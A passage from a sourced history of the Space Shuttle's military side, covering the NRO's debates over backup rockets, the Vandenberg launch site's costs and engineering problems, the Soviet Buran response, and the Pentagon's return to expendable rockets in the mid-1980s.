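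The rule protected the NRO but hurt NASA. The NRO's satellites made up 30 to 35 percent of the Pentagon's planned Shuttle payloads. Until they began flying on the Shuttle, the large payload bay would have few of the users NASA had built it for.

### The argument over backup rockets

In July 1976 Charles Cook, the NRO's acting director, sent a policy statement to a committee chaired by George H. W. Bush, then the Director of Central Intelligence. According to The Space Review's *Big Black and the new bird*, the statement gave reasons for keeping expendable rockets. Doubts about the Shuttle's reliability would fade as it flew, but it would remain vulnerable, and there would still be practical limits on launching it. The government would most need reconnaissance in a crisis, when an enemy might have disabled both the satellites and the Shuttle. Cook concluded that the NRO had to consider keeping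 backup rockets even after it had moved to the Shuttle.

This threatened the Shuttle's economics, which assumed that nearly every American satellite would fly on it. Bush took a more favorable view that October in *Letter From the Director of Central Intelligence Bush*, telling the OMB that the country needed five orbiters, partly because losing one might otherwise leave too few for intelligence work. He expected Shuttle launches to cost much less than conventional ones, and he liked the prospect of refurbishing satellites and storing spares in orbit. But he worried about relying on a single launcher that needed a crew. NASA was studying an uncrewed launch and a short mission that would avoid Soviet territory.

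Almost six years after NASA accepted the Air Force's figures at Williamsburg, Bush also wrote that the intelligence agencies were "not beyond the concept stage" with satellites designed to make the most of the Shuttle. HEXAGON needed a long bay, but it already flew on the Titan III-D, so in late 1976 no intelligence satellite in firm development appears to have needed a capability only the Shuttle offered. The Space Review has raised the possibility that the original requirement described satellites that did not exist until a later NRO director pushed for them. Bush's letter supports that suspicion on width and weight, though forecasts made in 1970 for the 1980s could still have been reasonable.

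Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, replied to Bush a few days later. He accepted the need for backup rockets during the move to the Shuttle but said nobody could know in 1976 whether the NRO would still need them in 1985. Up to 40 Shuttle flights, including four to eight with military payloads, would take place before the Shuttle carried its first intelligence satellite. Currie left the decision to later officials. Jimmy Carter won the presidency in November, and most of those involved were soon replaced.

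Cook issued firmer guidance in January 1977. Until the Shuttle had proved reliable, the NRO would not design any satellite that could fly only on it. He also wanted the Pentagon to keep expendable rockets in case the Shuttle was "neutralized" or was unsuitable during a period of high tension. Where extra weight would help, engineers would design new satellites in modules, with a basic satellite that did not depend on the Shuttle and improvements they could add once the NRO trusted the Shuttle.

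The House Appropriations Committee's *Review of National Reconnaissance Program* (1977), a top-secret report by its investigators, put the cost of the NRO's move to the Shuttle at $467.1 million through the 1982 budget year. Backup rockets accounted for $266.9 million of this, or 57 percent, and in 1982 they would take $154 million out of $174.4 million. The investigators expected the NRO to be reluctant to give up its backups and urged it to keep checking that it was not overstating the need for them. The House had already told the NRO in a secret letter of June 1976 to move to the Shuttle as early as was practical.

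### Five orbiters or four

In January 1977 NASA, the Pentagon, the CIA and the NRO agreed on a fleet of five orbiters, which would make 560 flights from Florida and California during the Shuttle's first 11 years. The OMB did not believe that the Shuttle could fly so often and recommended paying for only four orbiters.

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote to Carter on November 11 that both launch sites and all five orbiters were critical, and that Carter should cancel the program without them. Less than seven weeks later, the Defense Department concluded that it did not need a complete fifth orbiter as long as the government could still order one. Carter approved both sites and four orbiters, with an option on a fifth. David notes that the Pentagon refused, as it always had, to pay for any of the orbiters.

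NASA revised its launch schedule in 1979 to suit the smaller fleet. The two plans, as reported in The Space Review, imply the following rates.

| | January 1977 plan | 1979 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiters | 5 | 4 |
| Flights | 560 in 11 years | 488 in 12 years |
| Flights per year | 51 | 41 |
| Yearly flights per orbiter | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Carter accepted the OMB's smaller fleet, but NASA still assumed that each orbiter would fly about every five weeks, which the OMB doubted.

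### Hans Mark and the 1978 directive

Hans Mark, a physicist who had directed NASA's Ames Research Center since 1969, took over the NRO in August 1977. He wanted military satellites on the Shuttle because it would be the country's most capable launcher, and because astronauts could check satellites before release and repair them later. Few people in the Air Force agreed, and Mark recalled in a 1997 interview that the officers who did were "basically not promoted in the end."

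By early 1978 the NRO had decided to design one of the CIA's satellites for the Shuttle alone. Its name remains secret, but Mark identified it in an interview as a large satellite for intercepting radio signals. Its antennas fitted more easily in the Shuttle's wide bay, and dropping the Titan III as an alternative launcher made the satellite simpler and cheaper.

On May 11, 1978, President Carter signed Presidential Directive 37, which set national space policy. All civilian and military government satellites would eventually fly on the Shuttle, and national security missions would have priority. Congress ordered the Pentagon to produce a detailed plan by the end of the year. Only satellites that entered final design before 1980 had to keep a backup rocket, and engineers would optimize the rest for the Shuttle. On June 26, Defense Secretary Harold Brown promised Carter that military satellites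 would begin moving to the Shuttle in Florida in 1981 and in California in 1983. The Shuttle would carry all of them by 1985, when use of the backup rockets would end.

Mitchell's history defends Mark, a controversial figure inside the NRO, as carrying out the president's directive. The dates support this only in part. The NRO chose a shuttle-only satellite some months before Carter signed the directive, and about a year after Cook had prohibited such designs. But Mark did not create the pressure to move to the shuttle. In 1976 the House had asked for an early move, and according to the NRO's 1981 paper, neither Congress nor the Carter administration liked the older policy. Mark probably hastened a change that elected officials already wanted, and he made it harder to undo by applying it to satellite design.

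Mark also supported proposals to use the Shuttle itself for reconnaissance. In one, DAMON, an orbiter would carry a camera adapted from HEXAGON on two or three special flights a year. Congress canceled DAMON after Mark had left the NRO, according to The Space Review's *A little more light in the shadows*. HEXAGON had helped to set the length of the payload bay but never flew in it. The NRO planned to retire the satellite at about the time the California launch site opened.

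In a 1987 book, written after the Challenger accident, Mark conceded that military caution about the Shuttle had probably been justified. He gave particular credit to Jimmie Hill, who had led the opposition inside the NRO and had usually reached a compromise with him.

### Satellites that could fly on nothing else

The Shuttle's bay had 2.25 times the cross-section of the widest satellite that the Titan III-D could carry. NRO planners considered using the extra room for antennas that would unfold to a larger size and for telescopes with wider mirrors, which collect more light and can show finer detail. A satellite could also depend on the Shuttle because of its weight or because its design required astronauts to help deploy it.

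A satellite that might fly on either the Shuttle or an expendable rocket had to fit the rocket's smaller payload space and also withstand the conditions of the Shuttle's bay, which meant extra work for engineers. Designing for the Shuttle alone avoided this work, so each decision to do so could look sensible to the people responsible for that satellite.

The decision became difficult to reverse once manufacturing began. To leave the Shuttle, the NRO would have had to redesign the satellite with smaller antennas or less weight, or pay for a larger rocket, and either would have taken years. Satellites that still fitted on a Titan would also lose that option when the Pentagon stopped buying expendable rockets. According to a paper released by the NRO, a review by the Deputy Secretary of Defense had changed nothing, and critical programs were "proceeding steadily toward exclusive Shuttle commitment."

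Schedule changes made relying on the Shuttle riskier. When the NRO changed its policy in mid-1978, NASA expected the Shuttle to be operational in August 1980, which left several years to fix any problems before the new satellites were ready. The Shuttle then slipped by more than two years, while Congress and the administration agreed to launch the satellites sooner. According to The Space Review, the 1981 paper acknowledged much discussion about whether moving everything to the Shuttle was wise. Under the plan at that time, every reconnaissance program would depend on the Shuttle by the end of 1985. Although the Pentagon won approval for a new large rocket in the mid-1980s, the NRO still had nearly half a dozen satellites that could fly only on the Shuttle when Challenger was lost in January 1986.

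In 1970 the military could do without the Shuttle. By 1980 it was losing that advantage because the NRO had satellites on order that only NASA could launch.

### Secret flights from an open agency

Bush had warned in 1976 that NASA had always worked in the open, while the intelligence satellites had depended on tight secrecy for more than a decade. Nobody had yet worked out how to combine the two. Other government agencies and foreign customers would also use the Shuttle, so the NRO could not close off the whole program.

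Mission control was the most expensive problem. In January 1977 a joint committee recommended that the Pentagon have its own facilities at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. The facilities would cost $215 million over 12 years and would probably not be ready for the first secret flight, then planned for 1982. Alan Lovelace, NASA's deputy administrator, proposed handing the existing control center and the crew simulator to the military for particular flights. NASA could have done this at most four times a year, which would have been enough only until 1983.

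Later in 1977 another committee proposed isolating part of the Houston building instead, with military controllers following their payload from a secret area on the third floor. The committee still wanted a separate military center in the long run. In early 1980, before the Shuttle had flown, the Air Force chose a site near Colorado Springs, Colorado, and began preparing to fund a center that would open in 1985.

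Secrecy also affected the crew. Planners apparently first intended to keep the purpose of a classified satellite from the commander and pilot and tell only the payload specialists, who looked after the cargo. The government later gave flight crews the necessary clearances. In January 1979 Mark set up a program of Manned Space Flight Engineers to train military crew members to handle secret payloads.

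The Shuttle reached only low orbits, so the roughly 35 percent of NASA's and the Pentagon's satellites that had to go higher also needed another rocket stage. NASA planned to use the Inertial Upper Stage, to which the Pentagon contributed substantial funds, until the space tug replaced it between 1983 and 1986. NASA canceled the tug in 1977 because of the cost and turned to the Centaur, an existing upper stage that raised serious safety problems in a crewed vehicle.

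The loss of the tug damaged the economic argument that had helped NASA win approval in 1972. Heiss and Morgenstern's estimate of the savings from reusing satellites had assumed that the tug would bring them down from high orbits. Without it, crews could retrieve only satellites in low orbits. The House investigators found doubts about retrieving those too. By the time an intelligence satellite came home, its equipment might be old and intelligence needs might have changed. Even minor repairs in orbit looked uncertain, because the satellites were complex and the bay left little space to work on large ones. Nevertheless, the NRO planned at least one retrieval and one repair each year from about 1985.

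NASA and the Pentagon also had to agree on a price for launches. They signed a general agreement in January 1977, but Mark later compared the process to picking numbers out of the air without upsetting potential customers. NASA had to recover its costs, while the NRO had a budgetary reason to resist a high price. According to The Space Review, the NRO's *Transition Plan for Defense and Intelligence Satellites to the Space Transportation System* (1978) indicates that the cost of launching on Air Force rockets did not appear in the NRO's budget. NASA, however, would bill the NRO for Shuttle launches. Moving to the Shuttle could therefore save the government money and still appear as a new expense in the NRO's budget.

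### SALT II and the 1979 review

By 1979 the Shuttle was late and over budget, with technical problems still unsolved, and the White House had to decide whether to keep paying for it. Carter was also negotiating SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that would limit the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate would not ratify it unless the administration could show that it would detect Soviet cheating.

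In his 1997 interview, Mark said that Carter's intense desire to get the treaty approved gave the NRO a chance to expand, because officials would have to testify that they could "monitor and verify" it. Mark argued that the large signals satellite, which was part of the monitoring plan, was vital for arms control. American signals satellites collected what the House investigators called foreign instrumentation signals, which include the data a missile radios back during a test. According to Mark, the new satellite needed the Shuttle because the NRO would have had to reduce its capability to fit it on an existing rocket.

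Brown accepted the argument and was prepared to ask Carter for help with the Shuttle's development problems. According to David's summary of Mark's account, Brown persuaded the president to give the Shuttle an additional $1 billion from the Air Force's budget. The Pentagon, which had refused for a decade to buy orbiters, now covered part of NASA's shortfall.

The claim that SALT II helped save the Shuttle rests heavily on Mark, who had promoted both the satellite and the Shuttle. The new satellite was also not the only means of monitoring Soviet compliance with arms agreements. HEXAGON, which flew on the Titan, did this too, and the House investigators had described it as one of HEXAGON's main contributions. The country could still have watched Soviet missiles if the Shuttle had been canceled, though a satellite that only the Shuttle could launch would have strengthened the administration's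 case to the Senate.

David dates Brown's appeal for the money to 1980, but Carter had asked the Senate in January of that year to delay the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If David's date is right, the treaty may have helped the Shuttle through the 1979 review, while the extra $1 billion owed more to the satellites that already depended on the Shuttle. In both explanations, military need was a reason to keep the program, but neither establishes that Carter would otherwise have canceled it.

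### Protection from the Pentagon

The military helped NASA resist the OMB in 1977 and gave it money when the program was in serious trouble. Brown's help was much more concrete than the Air Force's conditional endorsement of 1971. No other user of the Shuttle could supply $1 billion from its budget or tell the president that national security depended on the vehicle.

But Brown had more at stake because the NRO had given up its alternatives to the Shuttle. If the NRO had kept to Cook's rule, it could have launched its satellites on Titans while NASA solved the Shuttle's problems, and Carter could have delayed or reduced the program with less risk to intelligence. The dependence of NASA's military customers gave the agency stronger military support, but it also exposed both sides to any long interruption in Shuttle flights, the danger Cook had identified in 1976.

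Pentagon support for the Shuttle came mainly from a few senior civilians, including the political appointees Brown and Mark, while Hill and many Air Force officers remained skeptical. NASA had to build control rooms and give military flights priority to serve an organization whose staff often did not want to take part. When Carter lost the 1980 election, the Shuttle's critics in the Pentagon had reason to hope that the next administration would reverse the policy.

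Columbia made the first Shuttle flight in April 1981. The NRO's *National Reconnaissance Office Assessment of the First STS Orbital Test Flight* judged the mission highly successful and reported that it had increased confidence in the program. Under the 1975 policy, the NRO would have had to wait until the Shuttle had demonstrated its abilities in orbit before beginning the final design of a satellite that needed it. By the time Columbia flew, however, the NRO had already designed its first two planned Shuttle satellites specifically for that vehicle.

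## The California launch site and the Soviet reaction, 1972–1989

To launch the NRO's satellites into polar orbit on the Shuttle, the Air Force had to build a second launch site at Vandenberg, California. It spent several billion dollars on the site but never launched a Shuttle from it. The plan for a California base helped convince Soviet analysts that the Shuttle was a weapon, and the Soviet Union built a similar orbiter in response.

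### Converting Space Launch Complex 6

The Air Force settled on Vandenberg in the spring of 1972 and considered three places on the base for the pad. It chose Space Launch Complex 6, which it had built for the Manned Orbiting Laboratory and which had stood empty since 1970, because reusing the old structures was expected to save $150 million, according to Spires (2021), in *Assured Access*. The site, nicknamed "Slick Six," lay on former ranch land between a low mountain and the Pacific. The Space Review's *Vandenberg and the space shuttle (part 1)* (2024) notes that it was so cramped that an explosion at launch could have damaged nearby buildings.

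In Florida, NASA assembled the Shuttle indoors and carried it upright to the pad. To save money, the Air Force decided to assemble it on the pad in California. Planners first meant to do this in the open, but the coastal weather forced them to add a movable shelter. The buildings around the pad would roll back on rails before launch, and they had to stand clear of the Shuttle so that an earthquake would not shake them against it.

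The Air Force also had to provide most of the facilities NASA already had in Florida. It lengthened the runway and built a hangar for servicing the orbiter, a road for towing it to the pad and a dock for the external tanks, which would arrive by barge. The Space Review's *Vandenberg and the space shuttle (part 2)* describes a building for storing four spare tanks so that flights could continue if a war closed the Panama Canal.

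NASA forecast 60 Shuttle flights a year, 20 of them from California, and the Air Force built for that number. Sebastian Coglitore, an Air Force officer who launched NRO satellites from Vandenberg, called the forecast a "bogus mission model." He recalled that at a planning meeting in January 1977, NASA officials insisted on 20 flights at $15 million each, of which only four or five would be military. When the officers asked where the civilian missions appeared in the budget, the NASA officials told them it was none of their business.

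Brigadier General Joseph Mirth, who oversaw the construction, was just as skeptical. Twenty flights a year meant a crewed launch from a single pad every 18 days. The runway would have to stay clear after each launch in case the orbiter came straight back, and the coast was known for its fog. He estimated that each flight would cost $50 million. Both men were recalling these arguments long afterwards, but the forecast did fall. According to The Space Review, it dropped to about 17 California flights a year in 1977, then to 13, and in 1978 to four. Official plans remained higher. NASA's 1979 schedule still had 135 launches from Vandenberg in 12 years, or about 11 a year, and the Air Force's target in 1981 was still 20.

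Although the military had set the orbiter's cross-range and much of its size, NASA's forecast determined the size of the military's launch site, which had very high fixed costs as a result. According to *Space Shuttle* (1986), a summary by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, four launches in the 1989 budget year would have cost $416.6 million, or about $104 million each. Keeping the site staffed and ready without launching anything would have cost $200 million.

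### The auditors' objections

GAO had questioned the Vandenberg site before construction began in January 1979. The Pentagon's main argument for it was that a Shuttle launched north from Florida would fly over land. GAO's *A Second Launch Site for the Shuttle?* (1978) answered that the dangerous part of such a flight would take place over the ocean. GAO also thought that Florida could handle all the military and civilian missions projected for the 1980s, and that NASA could increase the weight the Shuttle lifted from there. It thought three orbiters could support a considerable increase in space activity, with a fourth to cover losses. Fleet size mattered because, according to The Space Review, a fleet of only three would not have needed Vandenberg.

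The Pentagon rejected these conclusions. Vance Mitchell's official NRO history dismisses GAO's work as amateurish, particularly the idea of reaching polar orbit from Florida. That judgment is too harsh, because rockets can reach polar orbit from Florida if officials accept the risk to areas under their path. SpaceX has done it since 2020 by flying south past Cuba. GAO's premise about the Shuttle's reliability was weaker. *The Space Transportation System*, its March 1978 report, had said that the danger to people on the ground did not justify a second site if the Shuttle proved as reliable as expected, but Challenger was destroyed on the program's 25th flight.

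The State Department was concerned instead that northerly launches from Florida might provoke the Soviet Union. A Shuttle flying that way would cross the Arctic and reach Soviet territory in less than half an hour, on much the same path as American missiles. One flying south from California would take about an hour and arrive from the opposite direction. GAO did not think this concern justified the California site either, but suggested that Congress find out how serious it was.

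### Delays and the final cost

The Air Force first planned to have the site ready in December 1982. The date slipped to June 1983, then 1984, October 1985 and finally 1986. Mark Cleary's *The Cape*, an Air Force history, reports that the program was already $265 million short in 1978, which forced managers to stretch construction from two years to four.

Mirth blamed NASA for much of the delay. He had expected 200 to 300 design changes a month, but by 1979 he was receiving 1,500. Some were only paperwork, but others affected the launch mount, the structure that held the Shuttle before liftoff, because NASA kept revising its estimates of how much the assembled vehicle would bend. At NASA headquarters, he announced a nine-month delay and blamed the agency for it. After an angry exchange, one of the NASA officials agreed with him. GAO examined the Pentagon's Shuttle preparations in 1981 and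 concluded that NASA had contributed to the problems but was not their only cause. Spires also mentions poor construction work and bad weather.

Published cost figures for the site range from less than $500 million to nearly $4 billion, largely because they measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.8 billion | March 1978 | Building the site and operating it from 1983 to 1992 | *The Space Transportation System* |
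| About $1 billion | August 1978 | Planned cost of the site | GAO |
| More than $2.5 billion | October 1981 | Expected cost of acquiring the site | Cleary |
| $453.8 million | October 1986 | "Total funding" through 1986 | GAO |
| "Several billion dollars" | Later account | Money spent before cancellation | The Space Review |

The two estimates from 1978 are compatible, since one includes ten years of operations. The 1986 figure cannot be the full cost, because it is less than a fifth of the Air Force's estimate from five years earlier. It may count only military construction, which Congress funded separately from equipment. Other accounts put the cost at $3 billion or at more than $4 billion. *From Shuttles to Rockets* gives $3 billion as the cost of the original 1966 pad, but the entire Manned Orbiting Laboratory program was projected to cost that much, so the figure fits the Shuttle conversion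 better. Without a full breakdown, the most defensible estimate for building the site is between $2.5 billion and $4 billion.

### Too little lift

The Earth's rotation gives an eastward launch from Florida about 915 miles per hour, roughly 5 percent of the speed a rocket needs to stay in orbit. A polar launch gets no such help and must also cancel the eastward motion it starts with. The orbiter and external tank together weigh several times as much as the cargo and must reach almost the same speed, so a small loss of total capacity takes away a large share of the cargo. This is why NASA had promised only 40,000 pounds to polar orbit.

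According to Spires, the Shuttle orbiters performed nearly 20 percent below their specifications, and the satellites had grown heavier. By the end of the 1970s, NASA was looking for extra thrust to launch a 32,000-pound reconnaissance satellite from Vandenberg. Cleary writes that designers added two more solid rocket motors to the Shuttle in 1979, which forced the Air Force to change the pad. The motors were probably meant to provide some of that extra thrust.

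NASA later chose to run the main engines at 104 percent of their original rated thrust and to make the boosters lighter. The new filament-wound boosters had casings of wound carbon fiber set in resin instead of the standard steel. Because the boosters dropped away long before the Shuttle reached orbit, each pound cut from them added only a fraction of a pound to the cargo. The filament-wound boosters never flew. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988) reported in August of that year that the Shuttle's lift from Vandenberg was still below the required level. The Shuttle could not meet the polar requirement that had helped fix its size in 1971.

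### Hydrogen in the exhaust duct

The main engines released hydrogen just before ignition, burned a hydrogen-rich mixture, and released more hydrogen as they shut down. In Florida their exhaust went into an open trench, where leftover gas could disperse. At Vandenberg it went into a closed concrete duct 300 feet long. If the engines shut down on the pad, up to 200 pounds of unburned hydrogen a second could flow into that duct, according to Belknap's *A Steam Inerting System for Hydrogen Disposal for the Vandenberg Shuttle*. If as little as one pound detonated, the pressure on the orbiter's base could reach NASA's limit.

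NASA raised the concern in November 1984, but the Air Force did not form a team to solve it until September 1985, eight months before its planned test firing of the engines on the pad. The team considered igniting the gas inside the duct, but could not prove this safe without extremely expensive full-scale tests. Opening the duct to the air would have meant rebuilding much of the pad.

In December 1986 the Air Force chose to use steam to keep hydrogen from burning in the exhaust duct. The pad already sprayed 122,000 gallons of water a minute into the duct entrance to dampen engine noise. The new system would heat this water under pressure to about 310 degrees Fahrenheit, so that part of it would turn to steam as it left the nozzles. Hydrogen cannot burn in any mixture with air if steam makes up at least 55 percent of the gas around it, so the design goal was at least that share. Engineers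 tested the idea on models ranging from a hundredth to a seventh of full size, and in December 1987 the program's technical advisers agreed that no issues remained.

According to Belknap, the Air Force had not yet chosen a remedy for the hydrogen problem when Challenger was lost in January 1986. Belknap thought that without one the pad might be unusable for any hydrogen-fueled rocket. This account contradicts The Space Review's second article, which says that crews had fixed or nearly fixed all the site's major problems by the end of 1985.

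### Ice on the external tank

The external tank held liquid oxygen at about –297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at about –423. About an inch of foam insulated the tank, but moisture could still freeze on its surface, and ice that shook loose during launch could hit the orbiter's tiles. Computer models predicted that avoiding icy conditions would delay launches more often at cold, foggy Vandenberg than in Florida (Spencer, Bott and Whittier, 1986, *Laboratory Investigation of Lightweight Heater Tape for Shuttle Propellant Tank*).

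Engineers had already considered 23 ways to prevent the ice, and none was clearly satisfactory. Spencer and his colleagues tested thin plastic tape with a metal coating that warmed when a current passed through it. Tape buried halfway through the foam warmed the surface by only about 5 degrees, because most of the heat stayed inside. Tape at or near the surface, with slightly more power, warmed it by more than 60 degrees. The team estimated that a system for the critical parts of the tank would add only about 33 pounds to the Shuttle. Their report appeared eight months after the Challenger accident, when the Air Force was already preparing to put the site into storage.

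### STS-62-A and the closing of the site

In 1985 the Air Force brought Enterprise, a test orbiter that could not fly in space, to the Vandenberg pad to check that everything fitted. NASA named the first mission planned from there STS-62-A, with 6 for the 1986 budget year, 2 for Vandenberg and A for the site's first planned flight that year. Time had earlier reported that the mission was expected in October 1985 and that the orbiter Discovery would carry two satellites on a path that covered the Soviet Union. By the start of 1986 the launch was due that summer. The veteran astronaut Robert Crippen was to command it, and Edward Aldridge, the director of the NRO, was to fly with him.

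Aldridge, by then also Secretary of the Air Force, announced on July 31, 1986, that the three surviving orbiters would stay in Florida to work through the backlog of military satellites. The fleet was now small enough that Vandenberg was unnecessary. Contractors would finish the site and then keep it in working order with a staff of about 850 instead of 2,100.

The Air Force did not want to pay for even that. It canceled the remaining Shuttle tests in October 1986 and cut the site to minimum upkeep in February 1987. GAO had estimated that full storage would cost $25.9 million in 1989, about an eighth of the cost of keeping the site ready. In May 1988 Aldridge ordered the Air Force to begin mothballing the site. Aviation Week (1988) reported that uncrewed rockets would carry heavy military satellites to polar orbit from a new pad at the same base.

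That August, GAO warned that reopening the site would cost more with each year of disuse, and that the Air Force had no detailed plan for reopening it. GAO recommended making such a plan if the Pentagon still wanted to launch Shuttles from California. It later closed the recommendation without action because the Pentagon was unlikely to keep the site for Shuttle launches. The Air Force formally ended the Shuttle program at Vandenberg in December 1989. Other rockets later used the pad, and on June 16, 2026, demolition crews brought down its Shuttle-era towers to make room for SpaceX, according to collectSPACE's *Towers for California shuttle launches demolished for SpaceX rockets* (2026).

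### How Soviet analysts read the Shuttle

Much of what is known about the Soviet view comes from engineers and officials who described it after the Soviet Union collapsed. One of them, Yuri Mozzhorin, directed TsNIIMash, the main research institute of the Soviet space industry, which studied NASA's published figures. NASA planned 60 flights a year carrying 29.5 metric tons each, for a total of 1,770 tons. By Mozzhorin's reckoning, the United States was then launching about 150 tons a year. NASA also planned to bring back more than 800 tons a year, when almost nothing was returning from orbit. The institute calculated that the Shuttle would not make launches cheaper, and Mozzhorin concluded that it must have a military purpose.

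Soviet analysts correctly calculated that the Shuttle's flight forecast was unrealistic, but they wrongly took it as evidence of a secret plan. The White House's own reviewers had not believed the forecast in 1971 either, and they knew that NASA needed it to satisfy the budget office.

American secrecy made it easier for Soviet analysts to misjudge the shuttle's purpose. Anyone could read that the orbiter had a 60-foot payload bay, could glide 1,100 nautical miles to one side of its path and would fly from a military base in California. The military's reasons for these features were secret, so Soviet analysts had to guess at them. One theory was that the Americans would test laser weapons in orbit and bring them home for adjustment, which would explain the ability to return heavy cargo.

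The most alarming theory came from the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, headed by Mstislav Keldysh, a former president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1976 two of its spacecraft trajectory specialists, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, examined what an orbiter launched from Vandenberg could do on a single-orbit mission. They concluded that it could approach Moscow from the south, where Soviet warning systems were weaker, dip into the upper atmosphere, release a nuclear weapon and fly on.

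A diving attack on Moscow by the Shuttle made little sense. After dropping its external tank, the orbiter had only small engines to regain the speed it would lose in the dive. A launch also needed weeks of visible preparation, while American submarines could already strike Moscow at shorter notice and without risking a crew. The closest known American idea was the thinly documented plan to seize a Soviet satellite and land after one orbit.

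### The origin of Buran

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Soviet government issued the decree for a reusable spacecraft on February 17, 1976. A popular story holds that a study by Keldysh's institute frightened the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, into ordering a copy of the Shuttle, but the study is usually dated to March, after the decree.

The gap is only a few weeks, and officials may have heard the institute's conclusions before it finished writing them down. But at the end of 1973 the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons programs, had already asked design bureaus for proposals for reusable spacecraft. The study probably did not cause the leadership's decision, but it could have strengthened support for it afterward.

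Valentin Glushko, who took over the Soviet Union's largest spacecraft design bureau in 1974, wanted to build heavy rockets and a base on the Moon, but the military wanted an answer to the Shuttle. Because nobody knew for certain what the American vehicle was for, the safest course was to ask for one that could do the same things. The resulting orbiter, Buran ("snowstorm"), closely matched the American one.

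| | Shuttle orbiter | Buran |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 122 feet | 119 feet |
| Wingspan | 78 feet | 79 feet |
| Payload bay | 15 × 60 feet | About 15 × 60 feet |
| Cargo to low orbit | 65,000 pounds | About 66,000 pounds |
| Cargo returned to Earth | 32,000 pounds | Up to about 44,000 pounds |
| Cross-range | 1,100 nautical miles | About 920 nautical miles |

The main difference was that Buran had no main engines. It rode on a separate rocket, Energia, which could also launch other heavy cargo. But Buran had a long bay and delta wings because the American orbiter did, so requirements that the US Air Force had set for its own satellites and base also shaped the Soviet design.

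Buran flew once, without a crew, on November 15, 1988. It circled the Earth twice and landed automatically near its launch site at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. By then the Air Force had been mothballing the California pad for six months. Money for Buran ran out as the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia ended the program in 1993.

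## Military flights and the Pentagon's withdrawal, 1982–1992

Because the California pad never launched a Shuttle, all military flights left from Florida. The first military cargo flew on Columbia's fourth and last test flight, in June 1982. The Air Force had wanted to fly the DAMON reconnaissance camera on that mission. After Congress stopped funding the camera in December 1980, Spires reports, the Air Force used the same mounting pallet for a set of research instruments. The main one, an infrared sensor cooled with liquid helium, failed because its hatch would not open. Thomas Mattingly, who commanded the flight, called the cargo a "rinky-dink collection of minor stuff." Its real purpose was to prepare for later military missions.

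The shuttle then made ten flights mainly for the Pentagon, two before the Challenger accident and eight after it. In the table, inclination is an orbit's angle to the equator, which is about 90 degrees for a polar orbit.

| Mission | Launch | Main cargo | Inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-51-C | January 1985 | Signals intelligence satellite (reported) | 28.5° |
| STS-51-J | October 1985 | Two military communications satellites | 28.5° |
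| STS-27 | December 1988 | Radar imaging satellite (reported) | 57° |
| STS-28 | August 1989 | Data relay satellite (reported) | 57° |
| STS-33 | November 1989 | Signals intelligence satellite (reported) | 28.5° |
| STS-36 | February 1990 | Reconnaissance satellite (reported) | 62° |
| STS-38 | November 1990 | Data relay satellite (reported) | 28.5° |
| STS-39 | April 1991 | Missile defense research instruments | 57° |
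| STS-44 | November 1991 | Missile-warning satellite | 28.5° |
| STS-53 | December 1992 | Data relay satellite (reported) | 57° |

One article in The Space Review counts ten flights with classified intelligence payloads, while another puts the NRO's total at about half a dozen. The lower figure fits better because three of the ten, STS-51-J, STS-39 and STS-44, carried other kinds of cargo, which leaves seven. By any count, the military flew far fewer missions than the 20 a year it had expected in 1972.

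### Plans to bring back a HEXAGON

In 1982 the NRO considered using the Shuttle to retrieve a spent HEXAGON satellite for reuse. It had decided to stop building HEXAGONs after the 20th and rely on KENNEN, which needed no film, but the Pentagon's mapmakers and some intelligence officials doubted that KENNEN could cover enough ground. A single HEXAGON photograph covered a strip 370 nautical miles wide. Reusing a HEXAGON would provide a 21st mission without building another satellite, according to The Space Review's *Black ops and the shuttle (part 3-1)*.

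The earliest candidate for retrieval was due for launch in 1983 and would have to be collected in 1984, before the California pad was ready. NRO planners therefore examined a polar launch from Florida. The Shuttle would have flown north with an almost empty payload bay, dropped its boosters off Daytona Beach, and crossed the Carolinas, Virginia, West Virginia, Ohio and Canada. Soviet radar would have detected it as it came over the North Pole. The political problems "were agreed to be most difficult," according to an NRO memorandum. The planners seem to have dropped the Florida route quickly.

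The NRO then looked at using the Shuttle to recover one of the last two HEXAGONs after Vandenberg opened. Refurbishing the satellite would take 16 months, and a Titan could relaunch it in 1987. But HEXAGON's builders had assembled each camera around a leader strip that pulled the film through it, so technicians would have to take the camera apart to load new film. Engineers would also have to make the satellite safe to carry with a crew and strong enough for a runway landing. The declassified papers stop at the end of 1982 and do not record why the NRO gave up the idea.

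Proposals to use the Shuttle itself as a camera platform also failed. Thomas Taverney, a reserve officer who had helped operate HEXAGON, built a simulation for the NRO and found that HEXAGON's camera would lose too much detail at the Shuttle's altitude. In 1986, after a rocket failure destroyed the last HEXAGON, the camera's maker, Perkin-Elmer, offered to fly the one it had used for ground tests. The NRO refused, and years of testing had left that camera unfit for flight.

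### Aldridge's ten rockets

Edward Aldridge became under secretary of the Air Force and director of the NRO in August 1981. That November he told the National Space Club that it seemed illogical for the country to rely on three, four or five highly complex vehicles as its only "truck" to space. Official policy did not change at once, and in March 1983 the Air Force told Congress it would end Titan production that year if the Shuttle's sixth flight succeeded.

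The Pentagon changed its mind over the following months as the Shuttle's real costs emerged. Aldridge writes in *Assured Access*, an essay on the dispute, that each orbiter needed about 60 days between flights, not the seven NASA had forecast. At that rate an orbiter could fly six times a year and the fleet of four 24 times, compared with the 41 in NASA's 1979 plan. Preparing the orbiters took more than 6,000 people, about four times the expected number. Only Atlantis and Discovery could carry all the military's payloads.

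Aldridge also quotes a February 1983 internal memorandum in which NASA's deputy administrator admitted that the agency had inflated its flight forecasts "far beyond any realistic limits" to reduce the apparent cost per flight. The deputy administrator was then Hans Mark, who as director of the NRO had pushed for its satellites to fly on the Shuttle.

In January 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to President Reagan that relying on the Shuttle alone had been a "serious mistake." As deputy director of the OMB in 1971, he had saved the Shuttle from cancellation. The new launch strategy that followed his letter called total reliance on the Shuttle "an unacceptable national security risk," as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assuring Access to Space*.

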